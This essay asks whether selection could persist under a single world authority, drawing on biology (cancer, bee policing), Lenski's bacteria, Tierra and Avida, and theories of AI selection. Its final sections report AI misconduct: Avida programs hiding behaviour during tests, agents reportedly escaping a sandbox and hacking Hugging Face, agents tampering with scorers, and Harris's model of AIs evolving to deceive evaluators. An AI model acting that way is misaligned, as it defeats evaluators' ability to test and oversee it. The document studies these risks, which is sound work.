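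A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, raises a more basic objection. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working normally, and only members of the losing culture have reason to mind. Hanson replied in the comments that this is his point, since people value things about their culture that its successors would discard. He added that the fall of such a global culture would cause widespread destruction. His first answer makes his complaint much closer to Bostrom's than it seems. Both men fear that selection will remove what they value, but Hanson thinks the way to prevent this is to adapt first.

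Hanson considers two ways to increase competition as a remedy. Splitting the world into isolated societies would slow innovation, and reviving war, poverty and disease would, he says, do severe harm. He isn't confident that even these measures would be enough.

Assadi agrees that selection among societies is weak at present but gives a different reason. Technology now changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to spread everywhere before another becomes more competitive. If technological change eventually slows, the most competitive institutions will have time to take over. If population also grows until most people are poor again, societies will have fewer resources for anything that doesn't help them compete.

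## How bodies and insect colonies hold down selection among their members

The Tokugawa shogunate stopped its lords from racing to arm themselves for about two centuries. Animals have faced a similar problem with their cells for more than half a billion years. These cells descend from ancestors that lived and reproduced alone, and they still meet Lewontin's conditions for selection: they differ through mutation, some of the differences affect how fast they divide, and daughter cells inherit those differences. Selection within the body should therefore favour the fastest-dividing cells, even if they kill the animal, but in most animals it has little effect for most of their lives.

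A body constrains its cells centrally, in the sense that every cell carries nearly the same genome, which controls when it may divide, and hardly any cell can survive outside the body. But no cell rules the others. This arrangement is a little like Forethought's proposal to put a copy of the same nightwatchman on every probe.

### Growth from a single cell

Most animals grow from one fertilised egg, so their cells are genetically identical except for new mutations. In terms of the Price equation, selection among cells has almost no heritable variation to act on.

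Selection can also favor self-sacrifice among cells with identical genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if rB > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness (roughly, the chance that they share a gene through common descent). Between full siblings r is 0.5, so the recipient must gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper gives up. Between identical cells r is 1, so a skin cell's sterility helps spread its genes whenever it increases the body's reproduction by more than the cell gives up.

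Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals* that starting each generation from one cell also makes it harder for mutant cells that exploit others to persist across generations. A mutant cell line that only produces eggs or sperm might spread within one body, because other cells do the rest of the work. But a body that grows from one of its eggs inherits the mutation in every cell, so it has no cooperative cells to exploit and competes poorly with other bodies.

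The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms groups by gathering cells that had lived separately. Some of the cells build a stalk and die, and the stalk lifts others as spores. Average relatedness in these groups is 0.98 in nature, yet some lineages still contribute more than their share of spores. Complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grow by cell division.

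Animals don't have to start from a single cell every generation, however. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, often reproduces by budding, and some flatworms split in two and regrow the missing parts. For decades, laboratories have kept flatworms that reproduce only by splitting, and these seem to function as well as their relatives that reproduce sexually.

### The germ line, cell death and the immune system

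Many animals set aside a few cells early in development as the *germ line*, from which all eggs or sperm come. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* this happens after only four rounds of cell division. If experimenters remove these cells from the embryo, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. A mutation that helps a gut cell multiply therefore dies with the worm, so selection among cells outside the germ line can't continue for the many generations that Yudkowsky's list requires.

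*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) tested both mechanisms on 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that set their germ line aside early had more cell types for their size, but those that always passed through a single cell had neither more cells nor more cell types. The germ-line result disappeared when animals were excluded. It is also unclear whether an early germ line helps by reducing conflict or by making development more flexible. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* proposes another reason an early germ line evolved, which is that organisms need to pass on healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Plants have no early germ line. One theory is that they can do without one because rigid walls hold their cells in place,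 which limits the damage a selfish cell line can do.

Selection can also occur inside the germ line. The stem cells that produce sperm keep dividing throughout a man's life, and some mutations make them divide faster. The mutant cells gradually become a larger share of the stem cells, so older fathers pass on certain developmental disorders more often than the mutation rate alone would predict.

Cells can destroy themselves through programmed cell death, which embryos use to shape organs and remove tissue they no longer need. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes several overlapping checks that make a cell die or permanently stop dividing if it starts to multiply when it shouldn't. A cell that dies this way loses nothing in evolutionary terms, since copies of its genes survive in the germ line.

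The immune system finds and kills some of the abnormal cells that get past these checks. It is less dependable than the internal checks because the inflammation it causes often helps tumours.

### Cancer as renewed selection

Cancer develops when mutations disable enough of these controls in one line of cells. Selection among cells then resumes, and the lines that divide fastest, survive longest or spread best take over the tumour. Aktipis and colleagues describe cancer as the breakdown of five kinds of cooperation: limits on cell division, controlled cell death, division of labour, sharing of resources and upkeep of the cells' surroundings. For example, tumours make the body grow blood vessels to feed them and dissolve the tissue that holds other cells in place.

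This breakdown is common. Cancer is the second leading cause of death worldwide and kills almost nine million people a year, according to *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives*, an article on the teaching of anatomy. More than 9,000 post-mortem examinations of animals found cancer in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. Some species rarely get it. Over 380 examinations of naked mole rats from laboratory colonies found no malignant tumours.

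Large animals don't get far more cancer than small ones, even though they have more cells in which it could start. *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017) recounts how the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed this. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so if each cell had the same chance of becoming cancerous each year, a person would develop 30,000 times as many cancers in a lifetime as a mouse. The actual risks are not vastly different. *Cancer risk across mammals* used records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species and found that a species' risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of its body mass and life expectancy.

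Some recent studies do find slightly more cancer in larger species. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, replies that the paradox remains because the predicted rise is far larger. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, warn that the usual statistical methods often do not properly account for uncertainty.

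The likely explanation is that larger species evolved stronger defences. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, points out that among humans, taller people do get more cancer, as expected if they have more cells but the same defences as shorter people. So control remains possible as the number of units grows, provided the controls improve too.

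Nearly all cancers are evolutionary dead ends because they die with their hosts. Howe, Rink and colleagues explain that a tumour may evolve simple adaptations, such as a greater ability to spread, but has too little time to evolve anything as complex as an eye. Conditions within the tumour also keep changing. The body's defences, by contrast, have improved over millions of generations.

A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading from one animal to another. One began in a single dog thousands of years ago and still passes between dogs when they mate. Others infect Tasmanian devils and clams. These cell lines have outlived their original hosts and become parasites, and some have had time to evolve ways of avoiding their hosts' defences. A blood cancer can affect up to 95% of some softshell clam populations in autumn. These cancers resemble the colonists in Hanson's model who get beyond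 their government's reach. A body can tolerate a good deal of selection among its cells if that selection ends when the body dies, but a single cell line that escapes can go on evolving indefinitely.

### How honeybees police one another

A honeybee colony has one queen and up to 50,000 workers, all female. Workers can't mate, but they have ovaries, and unfertilised bee eggs develop into males, so any worker could have sons. Yet in colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

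Hamilton's rule may explain this. The table shows how closely a worker is related to three kinds of male, depending on how many males the queen mated with.

| Queen's mates | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker would pass on more of her genes through her own sons than through the queen's, but more through the queen's sons than through those of other workers. Selection can therefore favour workers that stop one another from reproducing.

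Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested this prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee*. Ratnieks describes the method in *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides. The experimenters took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one, and placed both kinds in neighbouring cells of the sort in which bees raise males. They then put the comb into another hive, above a grid that kept the queen away, so that only workers could reach the eggs. An hour later, many worker-laid eggs were gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against worker-laid eggs.

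In experiments of this type, only about 2% of worker-laid eggs and about 50% of queen-laid eggs survived. Losing half the queen's eggs would make policing very wasteful, but much of that loss seems to have come from the experiments themselves. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) followed queen-laid eggs that nobody had moved. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6% of those in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers. The queen soon replaced most of them, so fewer than 2% of cells of either kind lost an egg that she did not replace within three days.

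Cooperation in a honey bee hive depends on continual enforcement, because some workers try to reproduce. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a colony, although only about one worker in 10,000 lays any. If other workers destroy 98% of these eggs, workers' sons should make up between 0.1% and 0.2% of males, close to the observed 0.1%.

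A queen cannot police a large colony alone. Ratnieks contrasts policing by a queen, "one against many", with policing by workers, "many against many". A bumblebee queen can guard a small nest by attacking workers or eating their eggs. In a hive of 50,000 bees, a queen would miss nearly all the eggs that workers laid, but workers can still police one another because each additional worker is also another guard.

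A comparison of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps supports the relatedness theory. Among the species studied for policing, workers policed one another in all seven where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. They also did so in 7 of the 34 where they were not. Relatedness can't explain policing in the second group, but lost efficiency might. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that workers that lay eggs make the colony less efficient, which gives the others a reason to stop them regardless of relatedness, and that biologists had given this effect too little weight.

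Policing also deters workers from laying eggs. Across nine wasp species and the honeybee, fewer workers lay eggs in species where nestmates destroy a larger proportion of them. But policing can weaken if ants get used to worker-laid eggs. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports an experiment on groups of ants without a queen. At first, only 4% of worker-laid eggs survived a day with them. After nine weeks of regularly receiving such eggs, the ants let 77% survive, compared with 24% in groups that had received queen-laid eggs.

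A beehive comes close to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counted as a singleton without a ruler. It shows that thousands of individuals with partly opposed interests can hold down selection among themselves with no one in charge. It is weaker evidence that independent powers could do the same, because a state can abandon a treaty and carry on, but a worker bee can't leave and found a new colony. A great power may also be nearly as strong as all the others combined, unlike any single bee in a hive.

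### What rivalry between bodies contributes

These controls evolved through selection among whole bodies and whole colonies, without anyone designing them. Bodies whose cells multiplied freely left fewer descendants than bodies that restrained their cells, and colonies whose workers neglected the brood to lay their own eggs presumably left fewer too.

In nature, competition between groups of *Dictyostelium* keeps down the lineages that avoid building the stalk. When experimenters made selection act mainly within groups, those lineages spread.

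A singleton would have no rivals, so it would have to find the faults in its policing on its own, perhaps by trying different rules in different regions. It could foresee some failures and correct them without waiting for anyone to die, which would be a large advantage over evolution. But living bodies are not a fair sample of what happens when a large unit tries to control its parts. Bourke (2023) notes in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that lineages in which internal conflict became overwhelming may have died out and left nothing for us to observe. Bostrom makes the same point about planets on which evolution went badly.

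Even the best defences let some cancers through, partly because stronger defences would use energy that the body needs for growth, reproduction and fighting infection. A species can survive this because the cancers kill only some of its members, but a singleton would have no others of its kind to carry on after a fatal breakdown.

Bodies also have to suppress selection among their cells for only one lifetime, because each new body starts from a single cell. A world government meant to last a million years would have no such reset unless it created one, for instance by regularly comparing minds with stored originals, much as Bostrom suggested for new emulations.

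Bostrom's taxes and subsidies would leave the population varied, whereas evolution has relied more on reducing variation. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, conclude that policing played only a limited part in the evolution of complex bodies and insect societies. How groups formed mattered more. Bodies grew from single cells, and insect societies began as families in which the queen mated with only one male for life, so workers were as closely related to the siblings they raised as to their own offspring. Queens that mate with several males, and the policing that goes with them, came later. Theory also suggests that policing alone seldom suppresses competition completely, because each increase in enforcement brings less benefit than the last. Among possible future societies, a clan of emulations copied from one person would be most like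 a body, and a world state of varied citizens would have to rely much more on enforcement than a body does.

### The trend towards larger units

Biologists call the formation of bodies and colonies *major transitions in evolution*, a term John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry popularized in 1995. In each transition, units that had reproduced independently became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes. One simple cell began living inside another, which led to the complex cells that make up animals and plants. Some of those cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers.

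West and colleagues count a transition as complete only when the parts can no longer reproduce alone and conflict among them is negligible. In their view, human societies meet neither condition. Completed transitions are much rarer than cooperation. Cells have formed multicellular groups at least 25 times, but in most of these groups the cells are only loosely associated and can still live alone.

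Most larger units, such as bodies and insect colonies, formed from close relatives, but unrelated organisms can also merge, as they did in the complex cell. Its mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. They can now reproduce only inside the cell, and in most species offspring inherit them from just one parent, which limits competition between different strains. A federation of existing states would also unite unrelated members. To become as secure as a cell, it would have to make its members unable to prosper outside it.

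As Assadi notes, this trend towards larger units leads to a world government if extrapolated far enough. But it describes only the most complex organisms alive at each time, and most organisms are still single cells. Each transition also produced many units of the new kind, which competed with one another, so selection continued at a higher level. No organism has included all of life, except perhaps the first, and it would have lost that position as soon as it divided and its descendants began to differ.

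## Evolution in populations run by a single operator

The controls inside bodies arose because bodies competed with one another. A population in a laboratory flask, a hen house or a computer has a single operator, who controls the space and resources of its members. They cannot leave or overrule the operator. If evolution needed many top-level actors, it should stop in these populations.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

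In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve separate populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each day a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh broth with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The researchers keep conditions as constant as they can, but they don't pick the survivors. Bacteria that multiply faster make up more of the next day's 1%. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive and grow in competition with its descendants.

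The experiment moved to Texas in 2022, at about 75,000 generations (UT Austin). All but two of the populations reached 80,000 generations in August 2024, and those two were slightly behind (Barrick Lab, *80,000 Generations*). *Return of the coli* (Barrick 2025) announced the experiment's return to Michigan after 7,000 generations in Texas, which brings the total to about 82,000 by November 2025. At 25 years each, that many human generations would take about two million years.

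To find out whether the bacteria were still improving, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. One has a ceiling:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

The other has none:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here t is the number of generations and w is fitness, measured as the growth of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their ancestor when the two share a flask. On the first curve, w has a ceiling of 1.7007. The team ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out the other three because the standard test no longer works on them. All nine had improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by an average of 5.1%. The curve without a ceiling predicted 3.9% and the curve with one predicted only 1.3%.

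Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the first 50,000 generations using two definitions of fitness. The curve without a ceiling fitted better on both, but the difference was small on the standard definition, where it explained 70% of the variation and the curve with a ceiling explained 68%. So the gains had not stopped at the last measurement, but they had become very slow. If the curve without a ceiling is right, the bacteria will reach twice their ancestor's fitness at about generation 286,000, nearly 120 years after the experiment began. A limit could still exist beyond the data.

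Fitness in this experiment means beating a competitor. *The stagnation paradox* points out that after tens of thousands of generations of improvement, the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor did when grown alone. This is a small example of Bostrom's warning that success in competition may not be progress in any other sense.

The operator also failed to foresee some results. The researchers added citrate to the broth for its chemical effect on other ingredients, but one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on it, which the ancestor and the other eleven could not do. Several populations evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than the ancestor's and gained fitness faster as a result.

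If defenders of the view that evolution needs many top-level actors count the bacteria in a flask as actors, they must also count the subjects of a world government. Any world government with more than one subject would then contain many actors, and the claim would no longer distinguish a singleton from its alternatives.

### Hens selected by the cage

A poultry breeder has more control than Lenski, because the breeder chooses the parents. But breeding from the hens that lay the most can reduce the total number of eggs. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the best layers in a group are often the most aggressive, and they peck and sometimes eat their companions. In one commercial line, more than 20 years of selection increased egg production, but deaths from pecking and cannibalism among hens with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold, according to *The Impact of Early-Life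 Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment begun in 1982 that selected whole cages instead. Muir housed the daughters of each male together (nine to a cage, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*) and either bred from the whole family or rejected it. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival coming by the third. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since survival doubled while the daily rate of laying rose only from 52% to 68%.

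Muir kept the unselected comparison hens in individual cages. Their mortality was 9.1%, so by the sixth generation the selected hens were about as safe in a group as unselected hens were alone. But without unselected hens in group cages, it is harder to rule out that something besides selection also changed between the second and sixth generations.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* compared the two methods directly in Japanese quail. Breeders selected two lines for weight over six generations while restricting the birds' access to food. In one line they considered only a bird's genes for its own growth; weight did not increase, and more birds died. In the other they also considered each bird's effect on its companions, and weight increased.

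Muir's cages held sisters or half-sisters, which probably helped, as Hamilton's rule would predict.

Both kinds of breeder wanted eggs and fully controlled which birds reproduced, but they selected at different levels and got very different hens. A singleton that used taxes and subsidies to change its population, as Bostrom suggests, would also have to choose the level at which to select. If it rewarded individuals for what they produced, it might favour those who succeeded at their neighbours' expense.

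### Tierra

The operator of a digital population controls even its laws of physics. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory the ecologist Thomas Ray stocked with a single self-copying program 80 instructions long. Copies competed for memory and processing time. Ray set the mutation rate, each program's share of processing time, and the order in which programs died when memory filled up. Old programs and those that made many errors generally died first.

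He did not choose which programs should succeed, and they soon began to exploit one another. Parasites appeared that were only 45 instructions long and had lost the code for copying themselves, so they ran a neighbour's copying code instead. Some programs evolved immunity to them, and then a new parasite evolved that could overcome this immunity. Other programs then evolved that captured the parasites' processing time and drove them to extinction. The descendants of these programs included some that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and cheats 27 instructions long later invaded their populations.

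Ray had written none of this into the system. He concluded that the programs "invent their own fitness functions", because a program's success came to depend on its neighbours as well as on his rules. An operator therefore sets only part of the fitness function, and the rest changes with the population.

The part that Ray did set still had a large effect. Small programs had the advantage when he gave every program the same amount of processing time. When he favoured large ones, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, nearly 300 times as long as the first program.

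Ray could also stop evolution, but setting the mutation rate to zero was not enough when parasites were present. They copied inexactly and mixed pieces of code from different programs, so he also had to require every program to produce exact copies. This supports the claim that a singleton could stop evolution if it tried, at least where it controls reproduction completely. It also supports Bostrom's doubt that preventing copying errors would be enough.

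### Avida and the rewards for simpler functions

In Avida, a later system, the operator can also reward programs for particular tasks. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but do nothing else. A program that performed any of nine logical functions received extra processing time, with larger rewards for harder functions.

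The hardest function, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and marks every position at which they match. The shortest program that the team could write for it had 19 instructions, so a single mutation could not produce it from nothing. The team varied which of the eight simpler functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
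| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they produced more variants on average, about 21 million compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned a reward. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve pieces that could be used to build EQU, although no particular piece was essential. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

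An operator who wanted a complex ability to evolve would therefore do badly by rewarding only the finished ability. An operator who wanted to prevent one would achieve little by removing one or two of the intermediate rewards, because evolution found other routes.

Some of those routes passed through apparent failures. In the population the team studied most closely, a mutation destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, and when the team reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. An operator who removed every program that did worse than its parent would have removed the program with the harmful mutation. In another Avida experiment, Charles Ofria tried to eliminate mutants that copied themselves faster by testing each one separately, but the programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

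### Whether novelty runs out

Evolution can continue without producing anything very new. Researchers call evolution *open-ended* if it keeps producing novel organisms instead of settling into a state after which nothing fundamentally new appears. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Peter Turney proposes five conditions for it:

- Units reproduce, from one parent or several.
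- Units can split into parts or fuse into larger wholes.
- Inherited differences affect how many offspring they leave.
- New mechanisms keep arising that make the parts of a whole sacrifice some of their own reproduction for it.
- Variation is heritable, including variation in how units reproduce, fuse and enforce cooperation.

Turney checked the list against seven major transitions in biology, seven in human culture, and the origin of language, and found that it could account for all of them. This test is fairly easy to pass, because Turney defines fusion so broadly that farming counts as a fusion of humans and plants, and it is hard to think of a transition that would not fit. The conditions are also meant only to make transitions possible, not to predict how likely they are.

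None of the five requires more than one top-level actor. But a cautious singleton would worry about the second and fourth, because units that fuse and enforce their own internal discipline could become its rivals. The singleton might therefore have to choose between open-ended evolution and its own security.

Results from digital worlds are discouraging. Turney wrote in 2018 that existing simulations reach a point of diminishing returns, and he knew of none that met all five conditions. Tierra's longest runs had long periods of little change, broken by sudden shifts to new program sizes. Two of its communities died out after their programs grew about ten times longer at the same mutation rate, probably because such long programs could no longer copy themselves accurately. But the longest run lasted 2.86 billion instructions, or about two days at the speed Ray gives for the larger computers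 he used, so we can learn little from Tierra about what happens over long periods.

An operator may be able to restart progress by changing the conditions. *Innovation in viruses* reports 900 simulations of virus evolution. In a constant environment, fitness stayed flat in 505 of them, but when the researchers changed the environment, fitness rose in all 900. The *E. coli* populations kept improving without such a change, but mostly by growing better on glucose, and only one evolved the ability to use a new food.

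This stagnation is better explained by the small size and simplicity of the simulated worlds than by their having one operator. Tierra's memory had room for about 375 of the original programs, whereas a millilitre of seawater can hold a million bacteria, and the simulated worlds are far simpler than the natural one. A singleton with the resources of a planet could run a much larger and more varied world.

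### Selection on the operator

A singleton removes selection on itself, but Bostrom suggested that it might still run evolutionary algorithms internally. He added that we should not assume it would be as rigid or unimaginative as a large bureaucracy. Evolution in flasks, hen houses and simulations supports his suggestion, since one controller can keep selection going for as long as it likes and choose much of the fitness function.

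None of these operators is a singleton. A poultry company whose hens kill one another loses customers to a company with calmer hens, and Ray's colleagues could build a better system than Tierra. Breeders learned, partly because others tried something else, that selecting the best individual layers could backfire. A singleton that judged its methods by the wrong measure would have no competitor whose results could show the mistake.

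As a safeguard, researchers in Lenski's laboratory restart a population from a frozen sample when other bacteria may have contaminated its flask, which is why two of the populations are behind the others. A singleton could do the same with stored copies of digital minds, though this would erase the lives those minds had led since the copies were made.

Lenski's bacteria also pose no threat to his control of the experiment, and Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer so that its programs could not spread to real ones. A singleton would share its world with its subjects and would probably depend on the same energy and machines as they do, so some of the variants it allowed to evolve might be able to threaten it.

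## Whether today's AI systems are under selection

AI developers choose which models to build on, release or abandon, roughly as a poultry breeder chooses among birds. But several companies are doing this at once, and customers choose among their models. Some models also have public weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can copy and alter them. Each developer could therefore control selection among its own models without anyone controlling the overall direction of change.

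### Hendrycks's argument and the comparison with dogs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems would meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Developers would produce many systems, some would spread more than others, and new ones would inherit features of the old. Companies and armies would adopt whichever agents best helped them beat their rivals, and he expected those agents to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints. Altruism in nature evolves mainly where it benefits relatives or brings something in return. Hendrycks thought neither condition was likely to hold between humans and AIs that surpassed them.

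Hendrycks used "selfish" in a very broad sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, counts an AI as selfish if it automates people's work and leaves them jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is. A mechanical loom would also qualify, so an AI can be selfish in this sense without tending to deceive people or seek power. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks had offered no formal model, although biology and economics have many.

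The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them, and many breeds became docile as a result. The important difference is who controls reproduction, and so far humans decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't create GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders wanted vicious dogs and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

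They also doubt that a competitive market has to favour dangerous products. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The comparison is less reassuring for faults customers can't see. Plane crashes make the news, but a user may never learn that an AI agent faked a result.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment. They think humans may lose control even in the breeder scenarios. Breeding cows for the taste of their milk doesn't make the cows harder to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans control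 other species because humans have more of that ability.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent can act on the computers around it. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

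Müller and colleagues add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders worked under the same limitation for thousands of years. That is true, but a failure in animal breeding could not have caused a global disaster.

### Harris's theory of self-designing AIs

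*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), provides at least a first version of the formal model that Hendrycks's paper lacked. It models what happens when AIs design their successors and humans decide which of them receive computing resources.

In biology, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Without mutations, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, according to a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. These assumptions fail when an AI designs its successor, because it may produce something quite unlike itself in a single generation, and its line is very unlikely ever to return to an earlier design.

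Harris therefore pictures all possible programs as an infinite tree, in which branches lead from each program to the successors it might design. The amount of program n in the next generation is

y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

with the sum taken over every program m in the present generation. Here y_m(t) is the amount of program m, and f_m is its fitness, meaning the resources that humans give to its descendants. Q_nm is the probability that m designs n. Humans control f, but Q depends only on the programs.

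Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designed just one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness would fall forever. Humans could not correct this by moving resources to a better lineage, because there would be none.

A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants 1.5. A's line is larger at first, but B's overtakes it in the fifth generation and is about 120 times as large by the twentieth. Selection therefore favours the ability to design successful successors, even in a program whose own results are poor. Harris also proves that a descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects the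 prospects of its best descendants. If all the exponents exist, any line whose exponent falls below the founder's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

Harris gives two conditions that limit decline. Under the weaker one, every program has at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself. The geometric mean of the population's fitness over time then can't stay below η times the highest fitness of any reachable program. If η is 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of that maximum, and average fitness may keep rising and falling.

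The stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires that at least a fraction η of each program's offspring be exact copies that can only copy themselves. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest reachable value, and nearly the whole population ends up close to it. Locked copies of a good program can't get worse, so they outgrow less fit programs while unlocked programs keep searching for something better. A developer that keeps its old models in service has a partial version of this safeguard. So does the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Boudry describes. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks that humans chose.

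Without an upper limit on fitness, locking guarantees much less. One new program could be so successful that its offspring far outnumbered all earlier programs, and most of those offspring could be failures. If this kept happening, the fraction of useless programs in the population could repeatedly come close to 1 − η, even as average fitness rose to new highs.

Harris's most worrying result is that AIs can evolve to be as deceptive as their human evaluators' rewards can make them, even when real ability adds much more to fitness. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from ability and a contribution from misleading the evaluators, and the two evolve independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both contributions rise to their maximum. If ability could add at most 1.0 and deception at most 0.2, the population's fitness would end up near 1.2.

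Catching and punishing deception might not be enough to prevent it, because the strategies that evaluators caught would lose fitness and disappear, while any that escaped detection would keep their advantage. Ofria's Avida programs escaped detection by evolving to stop copying themselves during his test. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective measures, such as performance on a computing task, instead of human judgement. He concedes that AIs might still cheat on those measures, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

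The theorems describe what happens after unlimited generations, but OpenAI's numbered series has only reached GPT-6. They also use average numbers of descendants, which leaves out chance, and chance can decide the outcome among a few dozen models. The AIs in Harris's model don't communicate, form coalitions or merge their code. Real developers borrow heavily from one another, so lines of descent often merge as well as branch. The model is still useful for showing that human control of resources doesn't guarantee improvement or honesty.

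### Variation, inheritance and adoption today

Current models vary in how they behave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. One test covers 20 models and measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

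Inheritance is also easy to find. Hendrycks (2024) lists several forms in course slides: copying a model outright, modifying it by further training, reusing its architecture or training data, and having one AI imitate another's behaviour. The cheating rates only partly fit this picture. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven lowest places, so each company's models resemble one another. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash. One may not be directly descended from the other, but the gap suggests that a developer can change this trait greatly between models. In the Price equation, such a change belongs to the term for change within a line of descent, not the selection term.

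Evidence on unequal adoption is much weaker. People use some models more than others, but Gray Swan's results don't show whether cheating makes a model more or less popular. To find out, somebody would have to compare the models' cheating rates with the growth in their use. Price and ability may matter far more to customers than cheating, which many may never notice.

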